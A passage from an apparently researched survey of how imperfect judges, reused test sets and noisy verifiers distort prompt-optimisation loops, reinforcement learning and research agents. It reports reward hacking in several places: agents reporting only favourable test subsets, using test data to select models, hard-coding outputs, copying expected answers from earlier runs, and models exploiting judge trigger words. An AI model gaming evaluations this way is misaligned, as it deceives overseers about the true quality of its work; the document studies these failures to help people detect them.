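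These failures were rare, but sampling 32 answers would rarely reveal a flaw confined to the very top of the ranking. If a judge is badly wrong about the top 0.1% of candidates, best-of-32 picks one 3% of the time, best-of-1,000 63% of the time and best-of-4,000 98% of the time (own calculation). A curve that is still rising at 32 answers could therefore still fall in a much longer search.

### Judging programs by running them

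Searching for programs allows a direct comparison between a learned judge and one that checks the result. In *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) hid a short program built from six operations, such as adding 1 or squaring, and searched for a program that gave the same outputs on eight examples. A candidate's true value was the share of examples it matched. One judge ran each candidate on the examples. The other was a simple statistical model, fitted to 1,000 random programs and their true values, that predicted a candidate's value from counts of its operations and neighbouring pairs of operations.

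Random programs had an average true value of 0.079. With 2,048 candidates, the judge that ran the programs selected ones with a true value of 0.831. The learned judge's scores also kept rising, but the true value of its choices peaked at around 512 candidates and fell to 0.104 at 2,048.

The contrast is unusually sharp because the learned judge was very crude and the judge that ran programs couldn't be wrong, since the eight examples defined the true value. Ordinary software tests cover only part of what a program should do. In a larger experiment with about 10 billion possible programs, results with a similar learned judge levelled off, at 0.191 with 256 candidates and 0.184 with 4,096. Results with a better learned judge were still improving at 4,096 candidates, reaching 0.357. But both learned judges fell further behind the judge that ran programs as the number of candidates grew.

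Language models that judged Python programs without running them showed a milder version of this. Claude Haiku 4.5's choices had 84% of the value of the best available program when it chose between two, and 73% when it chose among 32. For the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6, the share fell from 86% to 82%, a drop small enough to be due to chance. The falling shares mean that selection became less efficient, not that the chosen programs got worse.

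Training against a learned judge did much more damage. Reddy M and Karmakar trained a small Qwen model on Python tasks for 400 steps, using a fixed learned judge as the reward. The judge's average score rose from 0.44 to 0.62. The true score, measured by running the tests, rose to 0.62 and then fell to 0.06 as the model's answers shrank to about 17 tokens. When the tests themselves supplied the reward, the model finished at 0.46, down from 0.69 earlier in the run. Each result comes from a single training run.

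The experiment closest to a keep-if-better loop was a hill climb on the six-operation programs. It tried 16 changes per step for 250 steps, or 4,000 judgments. When the judge ran the programs, the climb reached a true value of 0.869. With the fixed learned judge, it got stuck at 0.178 within about 15 steps. The earlier formula gives up to 459 nats for 250 such steps, compared with 6.6 for best-of-2,048 (own calculation). Yet the climb's final true value was higher than the 0.104 that best-of-2,048 reached with the same kind of judge, probably because the climb stopped at a nearby peak in the judge's scores and never reached the judge's worst errors.

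## Reusing one test set for a whole run

Most loops score every version on the same test items, because fresh items with known answers are expensive. The error from the choice of items is then persistent, because a version that happens to suit those items scores too high every time.

Reuse also lets a search collect these errors. Suppose the answers to a test of 1,000 yes-or-no questions are decided by coin flips. A program submits 1,000 answer sheets filled out at random and learns the score of each. If it keeps only the best sheet, it scores about 55%. If it instead reverses every sheet that scored below 50% and then takes the majority answer on each question, it scores about 79% (own calculation), because each score contains a little information about the answers and the majority vote combines it. The program's expected score on new questions of the same kind is still 50%, since those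 answers are coin flips too.

Statisticians call this *adaptive* reuse because what the program does next depends on earlier results from the same data. A keep-if-better loop is adaptive too, since each version builds on the previous winner. If a loop worked through the coin-flip test, changing one answer per round, it would have a perfect score after 1,000 rounds.

### How much a loop can learn from verdicts

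A loop that receives only its judge's verdicts usually gets much less information than this. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) present a theorem, proved by counting, that bounds the damage. They credit the theorem to 2015 papers by Cynthia Dwork and colleagues.

Suppose a loop runs for 20 rounds with four candidates per round. Each round has five possible outcomes, because either one of the candidates wins or the incumbent stays, so there are 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion, possible sequences of outcomes. If we hold the agent's own random choices fixed, each sequence leads to one final version. The test items then determine which of these versions the loop ends with, but they don't change the list of possible versions.

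For any single version on the list, the chance that its score on *n* random items is wrong by more than ε is at most 2*e*^(−2*n*ε²). For a list of *M* versions, the chance that any of them is that far off is at most *M* times as large. Setting this total equal to a small risk δ and solving for ε gives

ε = √( ln(2*M*/δ) / (2*n*) )

With 95 trillion versions, the limit on the final score's error is 6 points if the test has 5,000 items and 26 points if it has 256, with a 5% risk that the error is larger. With 16 items, the formula gives a limit of more than 100 points, which provides no guarantee (own calculation). The logarithm of the number of versions, *M*, is proportional to the number of rounds, so a run four times as long has a limit about twice as high.

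The argument fails if the agent learns more than the verdicts. Many more histories are possible if it sees exact scores, and an agent that reads the test questions it got wrong can write their answers into the prompt. The Ladder, which Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt designed in 2015 for machine-learning competition leaderboards, restricts this information by updating the best score only when a new entry beats it and by rounding the scores it releases.

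### How a lucky incumbent blocks its successors

Hu and Tang call it *lock-in* when an incumbent's lucky score makes it harder for later candidates to replace it. Suppose an incumbent with a true accuracy of 60% answers 12 of 16 questions correctly. A candidate then needs 13 correct answers to replace it. The next table compares this with a loop that tests both versions on 16 new questions (own calculation, assuming the two versions make independent mistakes).

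| Candidate's true accuracy | Chance of acceptance, same 16 questions | Chance of acceptance, new questions |
|---|---|---|
| 65% (better than the incumbent) | 13% | 54% |
| 55% (worse) | 3% | 32% |

The incumbent's lucky score blocks most real improvements, but it blocks an even larger share of harmful changes. In practice, rewrites answer many questions the same way as the incumbent, so they share some of its luck, and its score holds them back less than described here.

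A fixed set also limits the number of changes a loop can accept. Every accepted change must raise the score, and 16 questions allow only 17 possible scores. A loop that starts with eight correct answers can accept at most eight changes, no matter how long it runs. With fresh questions, it could keep accepting harmful changes indefinitely. As with any fixed scores, the last version can be worse than the first by no more than the combined error in their two scores.

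In Hu and Tang's loops, the inflation of the incumbent's score rose quickly and then more slowly, as expected from lock-in. The inflation figures are averages in points, relative to the starting prompt.

| Test items | Rounds 1–3 | Rounds 4–10 | Rounds 11–20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7.6 | 11.8 | 13.6 |
| 64 | 3.6 | 5.9 | 7.2 |
| 256 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 1.7 |

With 16 items, the measured effect of changes that replaced an earlier winner was too high by 5.2 points on average. The mathematical model for fresh items gives 9.7 points. This difference is also consistent with lock-in, but Hu and Tang did not isolate the cause experimentally.

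The number of good changes lost to lock-in is less clear. In the oracle runs, 16% of the candidates in the second half seemed better than the incumbent on the held-out items, while the loop's own test showed a gain for only 1.7%. Most of the apparent gains on the held-out items could be measurement error, since they were smaller than that measurement's typical error of 1.8 points. Only 2.3% of the candidates were better by more than that. These loops used 256 items, so a smaller test set may well block more good changes.

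Hu and Tang tested fresh items in only one setting, TREC, the question-sorting task, with 64 questions per round. Over three runs, the loops with fresh items accepted 33 changes, compared with 16 for loops that reused their items. With fresh items, 39% of the accepted changes were harmful, compared with 25% with reuse, and the final gain in held-out accuracy was 14.4 points instead of 21.3. This supports the idea that lock-in protects a loop when most proposals are bad, but the evidence is weak because there were so few runs and the fresh-item loops also had fewer usable candidates per round.

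### Scores and real gains over complete runs

Hu and Tang's main experiment followed a plan written before the first run. They ran loops with two of the small Qwen models for 20 rounds on the tasks from the oracle runs, and again measured the result on 600 held-out items. The example mistakes shown to the model came from a separate pool, so the test set's size affected only the judging. The table gives averages over eight runs, in points, and model sizes in billions of parameters.

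| Model and task | Real gain, 16 items | Real gain, 256 items | Final inflation, 16 items | Final inflation, 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | 13.7 | 24.2 | 17.3 | 1.4 |
| 7B, TREC | 14.0 | 20.4 | 16.6 | 1.3 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 (bank messages) | −0.6 | −0.5 | 13.2 | 2.7 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K (school maths) | 1.5 | 3.1 | 19.6 | 4.9 |

In every row, the 16-item score overstated the final accuracy by 13 to 20 points, and the 256-item score by 1 to 5. The reduction was statistically significant in three of the four rows and narrowly missed significance on Banking77.

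The effect on real quality was less consistent. On TREC, both models gained more with the larger set. On GSM8K, the difference between the sets was well within the margin of error. On Banking77, neither set produced a gain or repeated the decline seen in the exploratory runs. A loop can produce a real improvement even when its score is badly inflated. With 16 items, the 7-billion-parameter model's real quality on TREC rose by 14 points.

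One reason for the difference on TREC is that a larger test can detect smaller gains. Each question is worth 6.25 points on a 16-item test but only 0.4 points on a 256-item test. The smaller model's eight loops accepted 22 changes with 16 items and 46 with 256. The larger test needed 16 times as many evaluations.

Progress was harder for the loops that used the newer Qwen3.5-4B and started from an already good instruction. In the four planned runs per task, the reported gains with 16 items were 12.5 points on TREC and 14.1 on Banking77, but the real changes were −2.2 and 0. With 256 items, the reported gains were 5.4 and 3.3 points, and the real gains were 4.3 and 1.8.

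Four runs is a small sample, and the researchers added four more after seeing the results. Over all eight, the reported gains in the 16-item loops were 14.8 and 11.7 points, while the real changes were −1.5 and 0.2. These results are stronger evidence that small tests exaggerate progress than that they make the work worse.

### Two prompt optimisers

Hu and Tang found the same exaggeration in two existing tools for improving prompts. One of them, GEPA, uses a language model to rewrite the instruction based on failures on training examples. It keeps a pool of versions, scores them on the same validation set throughout the run, and returns the one with the best score. The next table shows GEPA's results in points after 1,000 single-item evaluations, averaged over five runs.

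| Task | Reported gain, 16 items | Real gain, 16 items | Reported gain, 256 items | Real gain, 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC | 38.8 | 19.2 | 15.9 | 18.9 |
| Banking77 | 18.8 | 1.2 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| GSM8K | 6.2 | −0.9 | 1.0 | −0.4 |

The real gains barely depended on the size of the validation set. A small set gives rougher scores but leaves more evaluations for searching. After 2,250 evaluations, GEPA had collected 91 versions with a 16-item set and nine with a 256-item set, but the real gains on TREC were 18.5 and 19.0 points. The reported scores alone would have made the small set look far better.

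When GEPA started from a strong prompt, its reported gains were much larger than its real ones. With 16 items, the reported gain was 25 points on both TREC and Banking77, but the real gains were 1.6 and 4.1 points. With 256 items, the reported gains were 3.0 and 3.7 points, and the real gains were 0.8 and 1.9.

These runs also give a rough idea of how much adaptive reuse adds to the ordinary winner's curse. Where GEPA's exaggeration was large, it was 1.1 to 1.4 times what the one-round model predicts after 1,000 evaluations. In the longer runs with 16 items, it was 1.5 to 1.9 times the prediction. The one-round model assumes that the loop chooses only once, from a pool of versions that were not selected using the test items. But GEPA had already used the same items to decide which versions to develop further, so its pool already favored versions that had scored well partly by luck.

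The other tool, MIPROv2, writes a set of instructions first, then searches among them. The set was nearly the same whatever the size of the test, so a smaller test did not lead to a wider search. On TREC, the prompts it chose gained 11.4 points with 256 items and 5.8 with 16. On Banking77 with 16 items, it reported a gain of 5 points for prompts that were really 1.6 points worse than the original, though that loss is less than twice its standard error. In three of the ten runs with 16 items, between six and nine candidates tied for the best score, and MIPROv2 kept the first of them, which was the original prompt.

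Even the final choice in a search can inflate the reported score. Zhang and colleagues tuned prompts for 11 open-weight models on maths and law questions, then compared the finalists on a separate set of questions. The winner's score on that set was too high by 1 to 3 points on average, though part of that gap may come from the reference they used, which averages over the finalists instead of taking only the best. For maths prompts found by random search, the winner's score and the reference agreed on whether tuning had helped in only 21 of 44 cases.

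### Agents that work for hours or days

Longer experiments with research agents usually have larger test sets and fewer rounds, because each candidate may need hours of training. Much of the evidence comes from MLE-bench, a collection of past competitions from the data-science site Kaggle. An agent's medal rate is the share of its runs that would have won at least a bronze medal.

Edan Toledo and colleagues found in 2025 that agents' medal rates would have been 9 to 13 percentage points higher if they had chosen their final entry by its test score instead of its validation score. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) reports this result and lists two causes: agents exploiting scores they calculate themselves, and reuse of the validation data for both the search and the final choice. The figure is an upper limit on what better selection could achieve, because no agent can choose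 by the hidden test score, and a choice made that way also benefits from luck on the test.

Hambardzumyan and colleagues then tested whether reuse was the cause. They ran agents for 72 hours on 30 competitions, three times each. In one version, the agents split the data and calculated their scores themselves, as in earlier systems. In the other, the researchers set aside 10% of the labelled data for the search and another 10% for the final choice. Both sets stayed the same for the whole run. A separate program did the scoring, and the agents never saw the labels.

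The researchers measured success by percentile rank, the percentage of competitors an agent would have beaten. Agents that scored themselves reached 56.8 after 24 hours and 56.3 after 72 hours, so two more days of work did not improve their rank. Agents with the fixed, hidden sets reached 71.8 and then 76.0, even though they had less training data.

Hambardzumyan and colleagues found that the final choice worked about as well with the data reused throughout the search as with data the search had never used. Test performance also kept rising when they chose by the reused set. They conclude that the earlier decline came from inconsistent scoring, in which lucky splits and programming errors produced false successes, and not from overfitting to a fixed set. This is good evidence that a hidden set can stay reliable through three days of reuse by current agents. They add that overfitting may still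 become a problem as agents get more computing power.

In some of the self-scored runs, a bug in an agent's evaluation code gave a perfect score regardless of the data. No later candidate could beat that score, so progress stopped. This is the most extreme form of lock-in, and more test data would not have prevented it.

*FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference between validation and test gains directly. It ran six research agents on 18 machine-learning tasks, with 324 runs in all, each of 100 steps and about 30 hours. One agent was Karpathy's autoresearch, which keeps a change if it scores better. All gains are on a scale where 1 is the full range of the task's measure. Autoresearch improved the test result by 0.192 on average, almost the same as the best of the other five, a much more complicated tree search. Its validation and test gains differed by 0.033 on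 average, or 17% of the test gain. Across the six agents, this share ranged from 13% to 30% (own calculation).

Some of these differences come from cases where the test gain was larger than the validation gain, so the average inflation is no larger than the differences and may be much smaller. In these runs, selecting on a reused set overstated progress by far less than in the 16-item loops.

In *Automating ML for Science*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) gave four agents 12 hours to improve the best published models on 20 scientific benchmarks. The agents worked with training and validation data, and a separate agent scored the results on test data the four agents had never seen. At least one agent beat the published result on every benchmark. Claude Opus 4.6 improved the results by 10.4% on average, and OpenAI's Codex by 4.4%.

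The experiment does not show how much the validation scores overstated these gains. But despite 12 hours of apparent progress, Opus did worse than the published model it had started from on two of the 20 benchmarks, and Codex did worse on four. Misleading validation scores could explain this, as could ordinary variation between training runs.

In a pilot study without the hidden test data, Zhong and colleagues found serious manipulation on five of 12 tasks. Some agents reported only the favourable part of the test set, and others used test data to choose a model or wrote the final outputs directly into the code. The counting argument does not apply here, because the agents had more information than the verdicts.

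### The case that reuse does little harm

Machine-learning researchers have reused the same public test sets for years, with surprisingly little harm. Bertran and colleagues cite two studies of this. In one, researchers built new test sets for two popular image collections. Models scored lower on the new sets, but improvements on the old ones mostly carried over. The other compared public and final rankings in more than 100 Kaggle competitions and found little sign of substantial overfitting.

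Bertran and colleagues suggest that successful strategies can be described in a few words. A good recipe for training a model consists largely of familiar choices, such as a type of network, an optimiser and a batch size. If a short message can convey the recipe, the message can't contain much information about the particular items in the validation set. The counting argument then applies to the number of possible messages.

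The experiment used agents based on Claude Opus. One agent used validation scores to search for a good model, making up to several hundred attempts. A second summarized the strategy, and a third tried to reproduce the result from that summary and the training data alone. The third agent could not see the validation data or the first agent's code or notes.

Across eight datasets, the first agent set a new best score 41 times. In 38 of those cases, the third agent came within 5% of that score, or beat it, using a summary of at most 32 tokens (short pieces of text). On a language-modelling task, 16 tokens were enough, but eight gave a clearly worse result. With an empty summary, the third agent only matched the first agent's initial attempt, so the few tokens contained the useful discoveries.

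In a second experiment, which used a stricter version of the Ladder, the searching agent learned only whether each new model beat the best so far. On all eight datasets, it did at least as well as agents that saw exact scores. The researchers allowed 50 attempts and seven improvements, which leaves about 14 million possible histories up to the seventh improvement. With 5,000 validation items, the formula guarantees that the score is within 4.7 points of the true accuracy. A tighter version for right-or-wrong answers gave limits of 0.6 to 2.5 points, depending on the dataset and the number of improvements. The scores actually differed from held-out accuracy by 0 to 1.9 points.

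In a third test that the theory could have failed, Bertran and colleagues gave agents direct access to the validation examples and told them to maximise the validation score at all costs. At 38 of the 102 recorded points, validation results were more than 10% better than held-out results. Agents working from 128-token summaries failed to reproduce the validation score at every one of those 38 points, but at only six of the other 64.

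The evidence from the summaries is mostly experimental, because the formal limit on their error is loose. For a summary of 32 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, with 5,000 validation items, the limit is about 20 points (own calculation). The argument also assumes that the language model had not memorised the validation data in its original training. The researchers think such memorisation is unlikely but could not rule it out.

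The findings are compatible with Hu and Tang's because the test sets differ so much in size. Bertran and colleagues used 5,000 to 50,000 validation items. Hu and Tang's loops also produced short instructions, of at most 180 words, and their planned runs used the test set only for verdicts, but inflation was still large with 16 items. Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of items, so an inflation of 13.6 points with 16 items corresponds to about 0.8 points with 5,000 (own calculation), which is within the range that Bertran and colleagues observed.

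Once a loop has used up its large improvements, more of its verdicts depend on luck, even if the test set stays the same size. Choosing a better network can improve a model by far more than the sampling error, and a yes-or-no verdict is then enough to find it. But late rewrites of a good prompt often differ by less than a point, and by then the loop will mostly be choosing between such small changes.

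A strategy that can be described briefly can still exploit a judge's bias. "Add more authoritative detail" is only a few tokens long, and a second agent that followed it would also score higher with the same judge. The gain in score would carry over fully to new items, but the text would be no better.

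## Is a judge that is right more often than wrong good enough?

There is a simple argument for not worrying much about a judge's errors. It has three premises:

- The judge accepts good work more often than bad work.
- Its accuracy stays the same as the search moves.
- Its errors are not concentrated where the search goes.

If all three hold, the argument runs, good changes should outnumber bad ones in the long run, and repeated selection should improve the work.

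### When better than chance is enough

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, describe a setting in which the argument works. They study a common form of reinforcement learning. A model writes several answers to a question, a judge passes or fails each one, and training makes the answers that scored above the group's average more likely. The outcome depends on the sign of

*J* = TPR − FPR

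where TPR, the true-positive rate, is the share of right answers that the judge passes, and FPR, the false-positive rate, is the share of wrong answers that it passes.

Suppose a judge passes 60% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones, so *J*, the difference between the two rates, is 0.1. The group's average score lies between 0.5 and 0.6, depending on how many answers are right. On average, right answers score above this and wrong ones below it, so training shifts probability towards the right ones. If *J* is zero, training doesn't systematically favour either kind, and if *J* is negative, wrong answers come to dominate.

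In the simplest version of the model, the probability *p* of a wrong answer changes at the rate

−η · *J* · *p*²(1 − *p*)² / σ(*p*)

where η is the learning rate and σ(*p*) is the standard deviation of the judge's scores. If *J* is positive, *p* falls towards zero. (The exception is a question that the model never answers correctly, because training then has no right answer to reinforce.) Rad and colleagues sum this up as "rate, not fate": noise affects how fast the model learns but not where it ends up.

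But the delay can be long. They estimate that training takes about twice as many steps when *J* is 0.5. For a judge that passes 75% of right answers and 25% of wrong ones, their equation gives 2.4 times as many steps to cut wrong answers from 50% to 10%, and 4.9 times as many to cut them from 50% to 1% (own calculation).

To test the theory, researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on Python problems for 1,410 steps and randomly flipped some of the verdicts. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the held-out problems.

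| Wrong programs passed | Right programs failed | *J* | Held-out problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The results changed in the predicted direction. The noisy runs had not caught up with the clean one when training ended, so the prediction that they eventually would remains untested. The experiment also did not test the other two premises. It held both error rates fixed and drew every error independently, so the judge's accuracy couldn't change and its errors couldn't cluster.

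### Peak scores and late scores

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on 374 basic Python problems. They added noise by reversing all the test results for a group of 16 answers at once with a given probability, making a new random draw each time. The table shows the model's average score on 90 held-out problems, where 1 means every program passed every test. The untrained model scored 0.487.

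| Noise | Best score during training | Average of two late checks |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.900 | 0.890 |
| 10% | 0.894 | 0.884 |
| 20% | 0.896 | 0.884 |
| 30% | 0.880 | 0.870 |
| 40% | 0.817 | 0.806 |
| 50% | 0.599 | 0.355 |

The best score is the highest that each run reached, so luck can raise it and it doesn't show any later decline. Up to 40% noise, this makes little difference. At 50%, the best score suggests that the model learned something, but the late average is below the untrained model's score, and the four runs differ hugely. The verdicts contained no information at 50% noise, so the only training signal that could still improve the model was a penalty for answers without code, which the noise did not affect.

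At 30% noise, *J* is 0.4, and the model lost only about two points. This is good evidence that training can tolerate many random errors, although the margins of error are wide. At 20% noise, for example, the measured loss was 0.6 points, but the true loss could be as large as 2.9 points.

Plesner and colleagues also replaced the tests with language models that predicted whether a program would pass them. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the trained model finished at 0.869, close to the clean runs. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it reached 0.704 after about 40 steps and then fell to 0.652, while the scores the judge gave it kept rising. Both judges recognised more than 90% of the passing results, but more of the smaller judge's passes were wrong.

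The judge seems to help early in a run and do harm later, but there was only one run per judge, and a late decline can have other causes. Llama 3.1 8B's score fell from 0.658 to 0.505 even when tests, rather than a judge, supplied the reward.

### Moving one incumbent

A positive *J* is not enough for a keep-if-better loop, because the loop compares each candidate with the incumbent, and the outcome depends heavily on the proportion of good candidates. Training instead compares each answer with the average of its group, so the direction of learning doesn't depend on how common right answers are.

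Let *g* be the share of candidates that are improvements, and suppose that all the others do equally large harm. The work gets better on average only if

*g* · TPR > (1 − *g*) · FPR

where TPR is now the chance of accepting an improvement and FPR the chance of accepting a harmful change. Consider a judge that accepts 80% of improvements and 20% of harmful changes, so *J* is 0.6. If half the candidates are improvements, it accepts four improvements for each harmful change. But in one of Hu and Tang's experiments, only 7% of later rewrites helped. At that rate, the same judge would accept 5.6 improvements and 18.6 harmful changes per 100 candidates, and the work would get steadily worse. To break even, the judge would have to be 13 times as likely to accept an improvement as a harmful change (own calculation).

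The same inequality explains why the program with 1,000 settings stalled once improvements became rare, even though its judge had a *J* of 0.9.

In Rad and colleagues' model, the proposals improve along with the work, because training makes wrong answers rarer. But the agent in a selection loop usually stays the same, and it keeps proposing harmful edits however good the current version becomes.

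A single mistake also matters more in a loop than in training. One wrong acceptance replaces the whole incumbent, while a wrong verdict in training is one of hundreds in the same step and shifts the probabilities only slightly. Rad and colleagues compare the chance variation in a group of *G* answers to random drift in biology, with fluctuations that shrink in proportion to 1/√*G*. By that analogy, a loop with one incumbent is a population of one, so its fluctuations would be the largest.

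### Errors that a model can trigger

*J* is an average over the answers the model currently writes, so it can change even if the judge doesn't. Suppose a judge is always right, except that it passes any answer containing a certain word. If 1% of wrong answers contain the word, *J* is 0.99. If training then spreads the word to all wrong answers, *J* falls to zero.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) tests errors of this kind, such as a judge that passes wrong answers when they contain a trigger. When the trigger always worked, "Certainly" held the model at a mediocre level and "python" made its performance collapse. When "python" worked only 80% of the time, it substantially delayed training but didn't cause a full collapse. At 50%, the model stopped exploiting it and learned almost normally. A likely reason is that a trigger that works half the time gets half as much reward on average as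 a right answer, so a model that can usually solve the problem does better by solving it.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such experiments, concludes that the error rate matters less than whether the model can find and reproduce the error. Random errors mostly delay learning. Errors that the model can exploit lead to plateaus or collapse, while systematic errors that it can't trigger cause gradual or limited harm. The review calls this evidence strong in a narrow set of settings and thin elsewhere.

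The assumption of constant accuracy fails most clearly when a model trains on its own verdicts. In Zhou's experiment with school maths, two rounds of training left *J* barely above zero.

An agent that doesn't learn can run into the same problem. Zhou also had judges choose among 16 programs per problem without any training, and selection alone was enough to find programs that the judges overrated. The gap between judged and real quality was 0.59 for a 1.7-billion-parameter judge and 0.38 for an 8-billion-parameter one.

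### Tests that pass the same wrong programs every time

Ordinary software tests make persistent errors, because a wrong program that passes once will pass every time. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) measured how such errors affect training. The experiment used 250 Python problems, each with about three original tests and about 100 extra ones. Zhang trained two copies of each of three small models (1 to 1.5 billion parameters) for 400 steps, rewarding one copy for passing the original tests and the other for passing the extra ones. Zhang then used the extra tests to score both copies on held-out problems.

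For the main model, from the Qwen family, the copy trained on the weak tests finished 0.2 points behind. The plan set in advance counted any gap under 1.5 points as harmless, and the upper confidence limit for the gap was 0.75. About 15% of the programs that earned a reward passed the original tests but failed the extra ones, and this share hardly changed during training. It also didn't grow in 800-step runs with the other two models, although the check on one of them could easily have missed a modest rise. So the tests stayed about as accurate as they were at the start.

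But the errors were heavily concentrated in a minority of the problems. Before training, Zhang had the untrained model write 16 programs for each problem and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. This check took little compute and flagged 77 of the 250 problems. On those, 46% of the rewarded programs were false passes, compared with 2% on the rest.

Some false passes are correct programs, because the extra tests have faults too. Zhang examined all 2,821 false passes from the main model and found that 48% were actually wrong, with an uncertainty range of 36% to 61%. Close to half of the reward given for false passes therefore went to programs with real bugs.

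A right program and a wrong one that both pass earn the same reward, so the reward doesn't favor the wrong one, which is probably why the bugs didn't spread. The models already made the same mistakes before training, so the weak tests seem to have let old errors persist rather than introduced new ones. But in 12% to 14% of the groups where at least one program passed, every passing program was wrong, so only wrong code was rewarded.

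The result fits Rad and colleagues' theory, which predicts that wrong answers won't grow while *J* is positive. But a test suite's average *J* can be positive even when its tests are nearly useless on some problems. In training, the other problems make up for those. A loop that improves a single program has only one task, so if the tests for that task are weak, every round relies on them.

### What a field report can show

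Production loops can fail in stranger ways. Wahi ran prompt-optimisation loops for several months on contract analysis, legal compliance and code quality, and reports eleven kinds of evaluation failure (the list itself has twelve entries). They fall into four classes: biased judges, faulty scoring software, wrong reference answers, and *reward hacking*, in which a system raises its score without doing the task better. Besides the judge that lost its rubric and the prompt that copied its judge's vocabulary, the cases include these:

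- An import error labelled some faulty contracts as compliant. An agent that correctly flagged missing tax clauses therefore lost points, and the optimiser responded by deleting the tax rules from its instructions.
- Agents with access to files found the results of earlier runs and copied the expected answers. They scored 47 out of 47. Without file access, the same instructions scored 68%.
- A judge gave 4 out of 5 for robustness to a service that would run out of memory under sustained load. A human expert gave it 1.
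- A judge tuned on 15 code directories matched the reference scores there 80% of the time, but only 52% of the time on the full set of 54.

A judge or test set can be right about most cases and still fail like this. The tax rules disappeared because one kind of case was consistently wrong, and the optimiser adapted to match that error.

A field report records what went wrong while people were trying to do something else. It is good evidence that a failure can happen in a real system, and it often explains how, but it can't show how common the failure is, because nobody would have reported errors that cancelled out. Wahi's test sets had only 9 to 100 cases, most results come from single runs with one family of models, and the systems are not public.

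So the report does not establish its broader claim that optimisation generally climbs towards a judge's errors instead of averaging them out. One of its own runs, on the largest test set, raised the pass rate by 11.1 points on the 81 cases used for optimisation and by 10.5 points on 19 held-out cases.

### How a judge shapes what the agent proposes

Some searches guided only by a language model improve the work. In *Evolution without an Oracle*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2025) had a judge check each candidate against a list of yes-or-no requirements. On a set of software projects, their method met 61.9% of the requirements, compared with 39.9% for the best rival system. But the search kept only four candidates at a time and ran for three rounds, too few to show whether a judge stays accurate. On two of the four benchmarks, the reported result was the judge's own score.

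Teng, Cai and An (2026), in *JET*, ran longer searches and measured the true reward separately. Their agent used a program to shop in WebShop, a simulated online store where each task is to buy a product with certain features. The true reward ranges from 0 to 1, with partial credit for a purchase that meets some of the requirements. In each of 40 rounds, GPT-5.5 rewrote the program, a judge scored the agent's behaviour on 500 tasks, and the loop kept the new version if its average score was higher. The true reward stayed hidden until the end.

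One judge used a fixed rubric. The other was a program that Teng and colleagues had fitted to clothing-shopping runs with known rewards, while the search used garden, beauty, electronics and grocery items. In a third condition, the model that rewrote the agent's program also scored it. The agent's program started at about 0.31, and the table gives averages over five searches.

| Judge | True reward on the search tasks | True reward on 500 new tasks |
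|---|---|---|
| The model that wrote the changes | 0.614 | 0.626 |
| Fixed-rubric judge | 0.697 | 0.701 |
| Fitted judge | 0.780 | 0.792 |

All three judges helped, and the gains carried over to new tasks. The fitted judge's lead on those tasks is about 3.4 times its standard error (own calculation), though each average comes from only five searches.

The fixed-rubric judge chose programs nearly as good as the best ones its searches produced. Its choices averaged 0.697, compared with 0.705 for the best program in each search. Picking the best program at the end of every search would have closed about a tenth of the gap to the fitted judge. The rest of the gap comes from better programs that the fixed-rubric searches never produced.

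A judge affects later proposals by choosing which version the next rewrite starts from. On average, the fixed-rubric judge preferred a program that wasn't the best so far in 17 of the 40 rounds, so many rewrites started from a worse version than they could have. The rewriting model also read the judge's comments. In one task, a customer wanted an ivory and blue rug, 2 feet 3 inches by 6 feet, for less than $130. The agent bought the right rug for $100 but in the wrong size, which earned a true reward of 0.83. The fixed-rubric judge scored it 0.32, and its comments criticized the price as well as the size. The fitted judge scored it 0.83, and its comments criticized only the size.

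A separate set of searches tested the effect of the comments alone. Without them, the fitted judge's result fell from 0.698 to 0.658. That drop is smaller than the typical difference between searches, so the comments' contribution remains uncertain.

In one comparison of 500 runs, the fitted judge did worse on complete failures, overrating them by 0.40 on average, compared with 0.15 for the fixed-rubric judge. But only 15 of the 500 runs were complete failures. The fitted judge was much more accurate on partly or fully successful purchases, which made up nearly all of what the search produced. Its worst errors were therefore on outcomes the search rarely produced, as the optimistic argument requires.

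In a second task, called PushT, a program had to push a T-shaped block onto a target. The fitted judge could calculate the overlap exactly from the block's position, so it made no errors. Programs chosen by this judge covered 77% of the target, compared with 62% for the fixed-rubric judge. On easier versions of the task, the fixed-rubric judge's scores were off by only 6 to 7 percentage points on average, so modest errors greatly reduced coverage. Even with an error-free judge, coverage stopped at 77% because the agent never wrote a better program.

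Another set of WebShop searches gives the clearest evidence that a judge can be better than chance and still not be good enough. Teng and colleagues used the judge as it was before fitting. On clothing tasks, its scores had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the true rewards, not far below the fitted judge's 0.85. But after 40 rounds, the agent's program averaged 0.28, no better than at the start. With the fitted judge, the program reached 0.70 in the same set of searches, well below the earlier 0.78, so results vary a lot between sets.

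The high correlation came from runs of a single program on different tasks, so it shows that the judge could tell which purchases had gone well. It may not measure how well the judge can tell which of two programs does better on the same tasks, which is the skill a loop needs.

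## What acceptance rules, audits and fresh labels repair

The owner of a loop can demand stronger evidence before accepting a change, check the result on data the loop has never used, or correct the judge. Each helps with some errors but not others.

### Random error: how large a gain to demand

The keep-if-better rule accepts any positive gain, which is too lenient if most proposals do harm. Suppose pilot runs show that an agent's proposals change the true value by μ on average, with a spread of *s*, and that the typical judging error is *e*. Before seeing a candidate's score, the best guess of its effect is μ. Afterwards, the best guess lies between μ and the measured gain:

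estimate = μ + *h*² · (measured gain − μ)

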